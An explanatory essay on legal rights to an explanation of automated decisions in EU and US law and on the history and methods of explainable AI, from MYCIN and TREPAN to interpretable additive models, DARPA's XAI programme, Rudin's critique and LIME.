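In SCHUFA, the Court did not settle how much an agency has to explain, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* observes. It addressed that question later, in a case about a phone contract.

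### The refused phone contract

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused to give a customer, CK, a new or extended contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria indicated that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company had told CK her score and said that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. It appealed, claiming that anything further was a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company, finding that CK could not understand from this information how it had arrived at her score.

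The judgment was final, but CK still did not get an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went to court again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose, and the expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
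- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value (everyone aged 30 to 39 might count the same, for instance)

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information, so the company would have to provide a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

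The information that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment had been that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court therefore asked the CJEU whether people are entitled to enough information to check whether an explanation is true.

### Why a formula is not enough

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the automated procedure and its result. Much like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned that people cannot properly use their right to contest automated decisions unless they first understand the reasons for them. It also relied on Recital 71, which is not binding by itself but can guide the interpretation of a binding article.

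Controllers must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because most people could not follow them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. For example, Dun & Bradstreet might have told CK that she would have passed with an address in another district. She would then know that her address had counted against her and could object to that, but she would not learn how much her age or sex had mattered.

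The ruling deals with all three forms of opacity. A company cannot rely on secrecy to refuse every explanation, and it cannot simply publish a formula and leave people without technical training to make sense of it. The Court also held that a system's complexity does not relieve the controller of its duty to explain. This last point is the most demanding because it applies even if the company does not know why its model gave someone a low score. The company would then have to find a way to explain the score or stop using the model for such decisions.

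The Court gave CK less help with verifying the assessment. It required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the actual assessment differed from the one it had sent her, and it confirmed her right to check that the data about her were correct. But it did not require the company to give her everything on the expert's list. A short explanation is easier to understand than a formula, but harder to check. If the company told CK that her address was the deciding factor, she could not test this without access to the system or to other people's scores.

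### How courts weigh trade secrets

The CJEU's answer on trade secrets partly makes up for this. If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's rights against the company's and decides how much the person may see. Because each case needs its own balance, the CJEU ruled out the Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

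This arrangement lets someone check the explanation for CK. An authority with the formula and a year of scores could find out whether the company applied the same rule to everyone and described that rule correctly. A similar rule in Wisconsin would have required Northpointe to show the court how COMPAS worked if it wanted to keep that information from Loomis.

Litigation is a slow way to get an explanation. More than five years passed between CK's victory in October 2019 and the CJEU's ruling in February 2025, and the ruling did not end the case. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Few people would sue for this long over a phone contract. CK's case should make later complaints quicker, since the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

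### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's rules don't cover decisions in which a person plays a real part, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of them. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when a "deployer", the organisation using an AI system, makes a decision based on the system's output, even if the output is not the only basis. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person subject to it must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

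Article 86 requires the deployer to explain its decision but does not mention the logic of the model. A bank might tell an applicant that an employee considered a credit score and her payslips, that the score counted for more, and that her existing debts were the main reason for the refusal. This resembles Buijsman's proposal that people should be able to explain the decision even if the model stays opaque. However, if the decision rested mostly on the score, the bank could hardly identify the decision's main elements without knowing something about what produced the score.

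The right applies only to high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, excluding those used in critical infrastructure. The list covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration and justice. It also includes programs that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. Other laws can restrict the right, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because it remains secondary to the GDPR. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, Article 86 probably matters most for decisions in which an employee actually weighs the system's output.

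It is unclear when people can start using the right. The Act as a whole was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted the amendments in June 2026 and that the EU's Official Journal published them on 24 July. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which kept the original date.

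Taken literally, the right to explanation has applied since August 2026. But it covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that none of its systems will be legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 by name if they had wanted to. She could also point to their reasons for the delay. Those given in a recital of the amending regulation include late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, and a bank does not obviously need any of these to explain why it refused a loan.

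Older systems may be exempt for longer. The same regulation confirms a grace period for types of high-risk system that were lawfully on the market before a cut-off date. Companies can keep selling them without additional obligations as long as the design does not change significantly. If the grace period also covers the deployer's duty to explain, a bank could avoid Article 86 by keeping its old scoring program.

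### Specific reasons in US credit law

US law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but Congress gave credit applicants a right to reasons in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A creditor that refuses an application, closes an account or makes its terms worse must give the customer a statement of the specific, principal reasons, or tell them how to get one. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor "actually considered or scored".

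Under Regulation B, a lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. But the regulation's official commentary, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at their address for too short a time.

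The lender has to choose which reasons to give. The official commentary, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the principal ones but sets no fixed number. It lets lenders compare the applicant's points on each factor either with the average for people who only just passed or with the average for all applicants. Suppose a bank awards points like this:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
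|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 38 | 45 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 24 | 20 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 36 | 38 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost 18 points for missed payments, 14 for time in her job and 11 for debts. Compared with all applicants, she lost 25 for missed payments, 10 for time in her job and 13 for debts. If the bank gives two reasons, the second will be her time in the job under the first method and her debts under the other. Both lists are accurate, but they would lead her to take different steps before applying again.

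A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies to anyone, including landlords, insurers and employers, who uses a credit score from a credit agency in an unfavourable decision. They must disclose the score and generally up to four "key factors" that lowered it, in order of importance. A lender may have to comply with both laws, because the factors that lowered a credit score are not necessarily the reasons for refusing a loan.

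### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. In 2022 it stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if they do not understand the algorithm they use. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that tick boxes on the bureau's sample form. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, the lender would probably break the law by ticking "insufficient projected income", even if it believed that her profession signalled low future earnings. If the algorithm cut her credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would probably have to name, for example, the type of shop or goods.

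The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

The duty did not change, because the circulars only interpreted it, and the 2023 one stated that it imposed no legal requirements of its own. Its main conclusion was already in Regulation B's commentary, which says that a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on the form if that was not the factor it used. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* describes changes to other matters, such as the treatment of policies that disadvantage a group without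 singling it out. Lenders lost the bureau's view on harder cases, such as those involving the applicant's profession. They now have more room to argue that a broad reason is specific enough, and less cause to expect the bureau to object.

### Other rights to an explanation

An EU directive on platform work gives people such as delivery riders and drivers a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system makes or supports. The platform must also name a contact person with whom they can discuss the reasons. Such a discussion is closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a written notice is, because the worker can ask questions. Member states had until December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The UK, by contrast, relaxed its general restriction on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, although organisations must still inform people about significant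 decisions and let them contest the result.

Since 2016, France has required more explanation than most countries, but only for decisions by public bodies. A citizen can ask how much an algorithm contributed to a decision about her, what data it used, where the data came from, and what operations it carried out. She can also ask for the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights, as applied to her case. This information is close to what the expert in Vienna wanted for CK.

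### Usable reasons and full understanding

| Law | Who must explain | To whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller | Anyone whose data it uses for automated decisions | The logic involved and likely consequences | When it collects the data, or generally within a month if it gets them elsewhere |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller, including a credit agency on whose scores lenders draw strongly | Anyone subject to such a decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | On request, normally within a month |
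| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Anyone who considers that a significant decision harmed her health, safety or rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request; no deadline in the article |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Creditor | A refused applicant or a customer whose terms got worse | The specific principal reasons | Normally within 30 days of a completed application, or on request |

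These laws require only a short explanation that a person without training can use to correct a mistake, contest the decision or improve her chances next time. They do not require anyone to understand the whole model or the applicant to follow the calculation, and they leave open whether the bank's own engineers could follow it. This is less than Floridi and colleagues wanted, because it does little for experts who need to find out what is wrong with a system and tells a refused applicant nothing about how the system treats other people.

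American law requires less explanation than the GDPR, but applicants get it sooner. A notice that gives "length of residence" as a reason does not explain the lender's procedure, and the applicant may have to guess why her address history matters. Still, she can get the notice within weeks and without hiring a lawyer, whereas CK had to go to court to enforce a right she had already won. Someone who wants to know which debt to pay off first may find a prompt, short list of reasons more useful than a fuller explanation years later.

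Both the GDPR and US credit law require the reasons to be true. The CJEU requires the principles "actually applied", and Regulation B requires the factors "actually considered or scored". A bank with a simple points system can read the reasons off its own table, but a bank with a large neural network needs some other way to find out which facts lowered the score. The second bank could easily give the applicant familiar reasons, such as debts and missed payments, that had little to do with the result, and the applicant would have no grounds to doubt them.

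## How explainable AI became a research field, and the case for readable models

The first AI programs that explained their conclusions were expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have collected from human specialists. People could read a program's reasons off its rules, much as a bank that scores applicants with a points table can read its reasons off the table. One of the best known expert systems was MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose a drug.

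### Programs that could list their rules

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example of MYCIN's rules. If a staining test shows that an organism is gram-negative, and the organism is round, there is strong evidence (0.8, where the maximum is 1) that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN chained such rules together and asked the doctor for any fact it lacked.

When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. In a sample consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. In response to WHY, it displayed its current goal of finding the organism's category, three facts it had already established, and the rule that required a fourth. A second WHY displayed the next goal, finding the organism's identity. The doctor could also use HOW to ask how the program had established one of the three facts. MYCIN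 then displayed the rule it had used or indicated that she had supplied the fact herself.

These explanations were faithful, meaning they reflected what had actually produced the output. MYCIN recorded each rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded, and drew its explanations from that record.

The WHY command began as an aid to debugging. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, one of MYCIN's designers had added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code, and the team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. They also had a moral reason to develop it further, since doctors are responsible for what they do on a program's advice and so need to understand that advice. In a later survey, 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program.

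MYCIN could show which rule it was using but not why the rule was true, because its program did not contain the medical reasoning behind the rules. Specialists could usually supply that reasoning, but students could not.

### Extracting a tree from a neural network

A neural network has no list of rules to display. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, tried to produce one after training. Their program, TREPAN, builds a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. An ordinary tree-building program learns from past cases. TREPAN learns from the network's answers:

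1. The network classifies all the cases in its training data.
2. At each point where the tree might branch, TREPAN makes up further cases that fit the answers so far and has the network classify them too. It considers at least 1,000 cases before it chooses a question.
3. TREPAN next expands the point *n* where there is most to gain, which it measures as

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

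4. It stops when each remaining branch almost certainly contains only one class, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

Here *reach* is the share of cases that arrive at the point, and *fidelity* is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A point that 30 percent of cases reach, with 80 percent agreement, scores 0.06, so it takes priority over one that 5 percent reach with 50 percent agreement, which scores 0.025.

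Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four tasks. C4.5 was a standard program for learning trees directly from data.

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Recognising promoters, a type of DNA sequence | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
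| Finding protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Predicting a politician's party from votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees TREPAN extracted were shorter and more accurate than the ordinary trees C4.5 built. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had an average of 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's.

The trees were less satisfactory as explanations of the network. The heart-disease tree gave a different verdict from the network for about one patient in 17, so it could not explain the network's verdicts for those patients. For the other patients, the tree reached the same verdict as the network, but perhaps for different reasons.

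### The pneumonia model

In the same decade, a project involving several American institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer, because hospitals expose patients to other infections. Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

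The researchers compared models by their AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, neural networks scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the simple weighted formula that the bank used in earlier examples.

Another team member was testing a program that was less accurate but learned rules people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic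 patients the care that had lowered their risk.

The researchers found the asthma pattern in the rules, although people often tell the story as if they had found it in the neural network. They inferred that the network must have learned it too, since both had trained on data containing it. They could have dealt with asthma in the network, for instance by removing that feature and retraining, but they were more worried about patterns they did not know about. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project therefore used logistic regression instead of the networks. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but its developers could see the weight and change it.

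Their caution seems to have been justified. When Caruana's team later trained a readable model on pneumonia data, it also predicted lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. The rule-based program had missed these patterns, but the team believes the neural network had learned them, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 conference talk.

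The case challenges the view that accuracy is enough. The dangerous pattern would have improved the network's score on held-out records, because asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care and survived. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the same model would suit a health insurer, which only wants to predict deaths under the usual care. The model's faults therefore depend on what people use it for. London and other defenders of accuracy could reply that a clinical trial would have revealed the deaths of asthmatic patients sent home. It might have, but only after some patients had died, whereas reading one rule was enough to prevent those deaths.

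The case also supports the reply to Robbins that people can recognise a bad reason they had never thought of forbidding.

### A model made of curves

A readable model is one that is simple enough in form for a person to follow how it reaches an output. Trees and short lists of rules are examples. Caruana and colleagues used another kind, a generalised additive model, and extended it with terms for pairs of features:

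$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

*E[y]* is the predicted probability of death. The function *g* converts it to log odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. The constant *β*₀ sets the average risk. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that shows how many points the model adds or subtracts for each value of one feature, such as age. The data determine the curve's shape, whereas in logistic regression it is always a straight line. Each *f*ᵢⱼ, which people can view as a coloured map, covers a pair of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, cancer raised the risk of death most in the youngest patients.

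The training program first fits a curve for each feature, then ranks all possible pairs of features by how much they would reduce the remaining error and keeps the best. The pneumonia data had 46 features and therefore 1,035 possible pairs. The final model kept ten pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

To read the age curve, a doctor finds the patient's age on the horizontal axis and reads off the score. The curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the average risk is 10 percent, or −2.2 in log odds, and all the patient's other scores are zero, her total at 45 is −2.47, a risk of 7.8 percent. At 86 it is −1.85, a risk of 13.6 percent. Her age doesn't affect any other single-feature curve, so the doctor can check this part of the model without considering the other 45 features, except where age is paired with one of them.

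Odd shapes in a curve can reveal problems in the data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, where most healthy people fall. Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no patients in that range. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered zero for every normal heart rate.

Readers can easily mistake the curves for statements about causes. Adding or removing a feature and retraining the model may change the shape of the other curves. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) gives the example of adding a feature closely correlated with asthma, which would probably make the asthma curve show a higher risk. A curve is faithful because it accurately describes how the model uses a feature, but it does not show how the feature affects patients.

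### Editing a curve

Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not change the model's average prediction. Caruana and colleagues suggested repairing the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) presented GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors make such changes with a mouse. Working with a physician, they used it to delete the asthma term from the pneumonia model. Deletion was the cautious choice because the records could not show how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatic patients without intensive care.

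They also changed the age curve, which dropped sharply after 100, as if people that old were as safe as patients 30 years younger. The physicians feared that centenarians would be denied care, so the team raised the end of the curve to match slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy on a sample of 5,000 patients fell by 0.0004. Two of the 28 patients affected had survived but now counted as likely deaths. The program also showed that the change mostly affected women, who tend to live longer.

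Edits like these depend on values as well as medical facts. When the team edited a second model, for sepsis in children, the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues would have made different changes to a model for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms can do more harm.

They also asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The model gave a lower score to people with almost no debt than to people with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have no experience of repaying it. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because they thought people should not be penalized for having no debt. Another wanted to ask a finance expert first. Two participants had removed strange patterns from models at work because American law required their companies to give reasons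 to applicants they refused, and some of those reasons would have made no sense to them.

Letting people edit a model creates a new need for accountability. One participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they liked. GAM Changer keeps a history of every edit, with space to record the reason for it. Because the model is readable, an auditor can also see the effect of each change. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards cannot stop someone from deliberately adding a bias.

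### How accurate the curves were

Caruana and colleagues compared their models with two opaque methods, random forests and LogitBoost, which both combine many decision trees. The researchers tested them all on the pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset from a hospital that wanted to predict which patients would return within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
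|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The comparison did not include a neural network, the kind of model the 1990s project had held back. On the same pneumonia data, the earlier networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them roughly level with the additive model.

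The hospital-return model was also much harder to read. It had nearly 4,000 features and more than 4,000 terms, and no doctor would study that many curves. So for each patient, Caruana and colleagues ranked the terms by how much they raised the risk and displayed the top six. One patient's high score came mostly from 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. A lender could use the same method to find the principal reasons for refusing credit. Because the curves average zero, this would in effect compare the applicant with all applicants, which is one of the two methods that the commentary on American credit law allows.

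The terms for pairs of features make the model more accurate but somewhat harder to read. *BAM* (2026) notes that each term can have a complicated shape, which makes the whole model hard to grasp, and proposes restricting each one to an ellipse whose position and size people can read directly.

### DARPA's programme

Explainable AI grew into a large field partly because the US military needed it. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began planning a programme in 2015, a few years after neural networks made rapid progress in recognising images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented the plan to researchers who might bid for funding. Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021.

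*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes two problems the program was meant to solve. Intelligence analysts receive recommendations from software that searches huge collections of images and video, and many of the recommendations are false alarms. An analyst has to decide which ones to report without knowing why the software selected them. Similarly, the operator of an autonomous vehicle has to decide which missions it can handle. In both cases DARPA wanted the user to understand the system, trust it when appropriate and know when it would fail.

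The users in these examples are the people making decisions. The programme's plans gave no comparable role to the people affected by the decisions, such as a person whom the analyst reports. This matches Robbins's view that explanations are for the person in control, but it leaves out the refused applicant, whom Floridi's principle was also meant to help.

DARPA planned three technical strategies:

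- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network so that it learns features people can understand, or trains a second network to describe what the first is doing.
- **Interpretable models** are readable from the start, such as lists of rules or models of causes.
- **Model induction** treats any model as a black box, observes how its outputs respond to different inputs, and infers a simpler model that behaves similarly. TREPAN was an early example.

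Eleven teams worked on these methods, while a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), the twelfth team's literature review, draws on philosophy, linguistics and research on teamwork as well as computer science. It cites the computer scientist Ed Felten's four complaints about algorithms: they may be secret, too complex, unreasonable or unjust. Mueller and colleagues suggest that explainable AI might help with complexity.

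The psychologists proposed measuring whether users were satisfied with an explanation, whether it gave them an accurate mental model (a working idea of how the system behaves), whether they did their task better, and whether they trusted the system to the right degree. These measures can give different results, since a user may be satisfied with an explanation that misleads her. DARPA had also asked the team to turn theories of explanation into a computer model, but this proved too ambitious, so they produced a descriptive model instead.

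In 2021, the programme's managers reported that about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies. They concluded that there was no universal solution, because a doctor would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. Researchers still lacked well-established measures of whether an explanation works. The managers had initially assumed that explainability and performance conflict, but they found some evidence that training a system to explain itself can improve its performance.

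### An agent without reasons and users with wrong ideas

One of the eleven teams, led by the company Charles River Analytics, tried to explain programs that play video games. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team's first program seemed to play the arcade game Amidar cleverly, turning into side streets at the last moment to avoid enemies. The team wanted explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy; without the enemy, it would have gone straight on". To produce them, the team changed the situation and checked whether the program acted differently, but its reactions made no sense.

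After much debugging, Druce and colleagues began to suspect the game-playing program rather than the explanation method. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player elsewhere. The program's score collapsed every time, even when the game had become no harder. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had learned no general rule for choosing them. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of the room only because the script says so. A less careful team might have published a plausible story about the program avoiding enemies. The same risk arises whenever people accept an explanation because it sounds sensible.

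For their main study, the team recruited people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the strategy game StarCraft II. The players could hand over some of their units to an AI helper that the researchers had sabotaged. One helper stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players understood the helper better and scored higher after studying explanations of its actions, but the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. Some players learned to lure enemies out of the corner where the helper failed.

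However, players' first impressions were difficult to correct. Some saw a few failures and decided that the AI was terrible. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. Many described the helper as a person who was "scared of the big enemies". To correct these impressions, the researchers led players through a tutorial and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. A bank that sends a refused applicant a list of reasons provides no such guidance. Later experiments have tested more directly whether explanations help people judge and contest decisions.

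### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. One of her reasons was that a simple explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, while one that does not always match is sometimes wrong, and the person who receives it cannot tell when. TREPAN's heart-disease tree, for example, disagreed with its network for about 6 percent of patients.

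Rudin also uses ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS as an example. In part of its analysis, ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores and found that race still made a difference after allowing for age and criminal record. But if COMPAS treats age in a way a simple formula cannot represent, race may have appeared to matter only because it was correlated with age. A model built by outsiders can therefore fit the scores quite well while relying on different factors from the ones that produced them.

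This argument works best against explanations that try to imitate the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "with €2,000 less debt, the bank would have accepted you", can be exactly true of a black box without reproducing it. But such a statement omits a lot, so an applicant might not learn that her postcode also counted against her. With a readable model, anyone can check what else went into the score.

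Rudin also argues that people often gain nothing by using a black box. She calls it a myth that more accurate models must be harder to understand, and criticises a graph in DARPA's plans that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. The graph contains no data, and Gunning and Aha themselves call it "notional". Rudin expects little difference in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, such as income or number of arrests. One theoretical reason is that many models usually fit such data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple.

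The evidence includes a three-rule model that predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data that ProPublica had collected. Anyone who reads the rules can also object that they treat young men worse than young women, whereas Loomis could not have established from his report whether COMPAS did the same. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO invited researchers to explain black-box models of loan repayment, and Rudin's team submitted a readable model that performed about as well as the black boxes the team had tried.

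Rudin suggests that companies keep selling black boxes because secrecy protects their profits, and because building a good readable model takes more skill and computing time. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

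### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

Some comparisons favour opaque models. Neural networks beat ordinary decision trees on all four of Craven and Shavlik's tasks. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) found that neural networks predicted children's asthma attacks in coastal Virginia better than models with a few readable terms. The readable models still improved on an even simpler model, in which the air pollutant sulphur dioxide appeared to protect children.

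A gap like this may come from the training method rather than from readability itself. On the heart-disease data, the ordinary tree, built by C4.5, was 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the network, but TREPAN's tree was only 2.7 points less accurate. Both trees were short enough for a doctor to follow, so most of the gap existed because C4.5 had failed to find a good readable tree. The pneumonia data show a similar effect. Medical experts had divided age into bands for logistic regression, and when Caruana and colleagues gave their additive model the same kind of bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

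Such results support Rudin's milder proposal. No general rule determines how much accuracy a bank would lose by using a readable model, so the bank has to measure this on its own data. A fair comparison requires as much effort on the readable model as on the black box. If explicability is a duty that only good reasons can override, as Cheon holds, the bank cannot cite accuracy as a reason to override it until it has made this comparison.

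Rudin's case is much weaker for images, sound and language, where individual inputs have no meaning on their own. An additive model of handwritten digits would have a curve for the brightness of each pixel, and nobody could learn from those curves what makes a 7. Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of earlier pictures, such as the head of a known species. These networks show which parts they matched, but they still compute similarity in an opaque way. For language, no readable model comes close to the abilities of a large language model. Rudin's advice therefore suits credit scoring, sentencing and many hospital decisions, while radiologists and users of chatbots still depend on methods for explaining opaque models.

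### Whether the field served its ethical purpose

Two reviews have compared the methods with the ethical aims that researchers cite for them. In a 2019 survey, Jessica Morley, Floridi and two colleagues sorted publicly available tools for ethical AI by the five principles and by the stage of development they were meant for, from the first business plan to monitoring after release. The tools were unevenly distributed, and the largest group offered post-hoc explanations for testing a finished model. The researchers suggested that explicability attracts technical work because explaining an output looks like a problem that mathematics can solve. They also found that many tools were hard to use, and that most aimed to protect individuals rather than groups or society.

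An engineer who first considers explanation at the testing stage has already chosen the model, so it is late to ask whether a readable model would have done as well. Post-hoc tools also address only the intelligibility half of Floridi's principle.

In a 2024 review in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Luca Nannini, Marta Marchiori Manerba and Isacco Beretta examined papers on explanation methods that mention ethics. They found that the papers engaged with ethical theory only to a limited extent, and often superficially. The papers tended to acknowledge that ethics was important but treated it as uniform, without working out what it required in a particular setting. Because the researchers selected papers that used ethical terms, their review probably overstates how much attention the field as a whole pays to ethics.

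## Explaining an opaque model after the fact

Post-hoc methods leave an opaque model unchanged and try to explain an output by examining how it depends on the inputs. Most can explain a model that nobody can read. Some only require running the model, so they also work when its parameters are secret. LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations are four of the best-known methods. They can give quite different reasons for the same decision.

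A hypothetical lender illustrates the differences. It scores applicants on three facts: a steady job (*J*), low debt (*D*) and no missed payments (*P*). Each counts as 1 if true and 0 if false.

$$\text{score} = 20 + 10J + 20D + 30DP$$

The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. A clean payment record is worth 30 points, but only to people whose debt is also low. One applicant has a steady job, high debt and some missed payments, so *J* = 1, *D* = 0 and *P* = 0. She scores 30 and the lender refuses her. The formula is simple enough for a reader to check each explanation against it, which nobody can do with a real black box.

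### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A model that is complicated overall may behave simply among cases that closely resemble the applicant's, and a simple model can imitate it there. TREPAN, the 1990s program, built one tree to represent a whole network. LIME builds a new model for every case it explains:

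1. It makes up variations on the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph.
2. It runs the opaque model on each variation and records the output.
3. It gives each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
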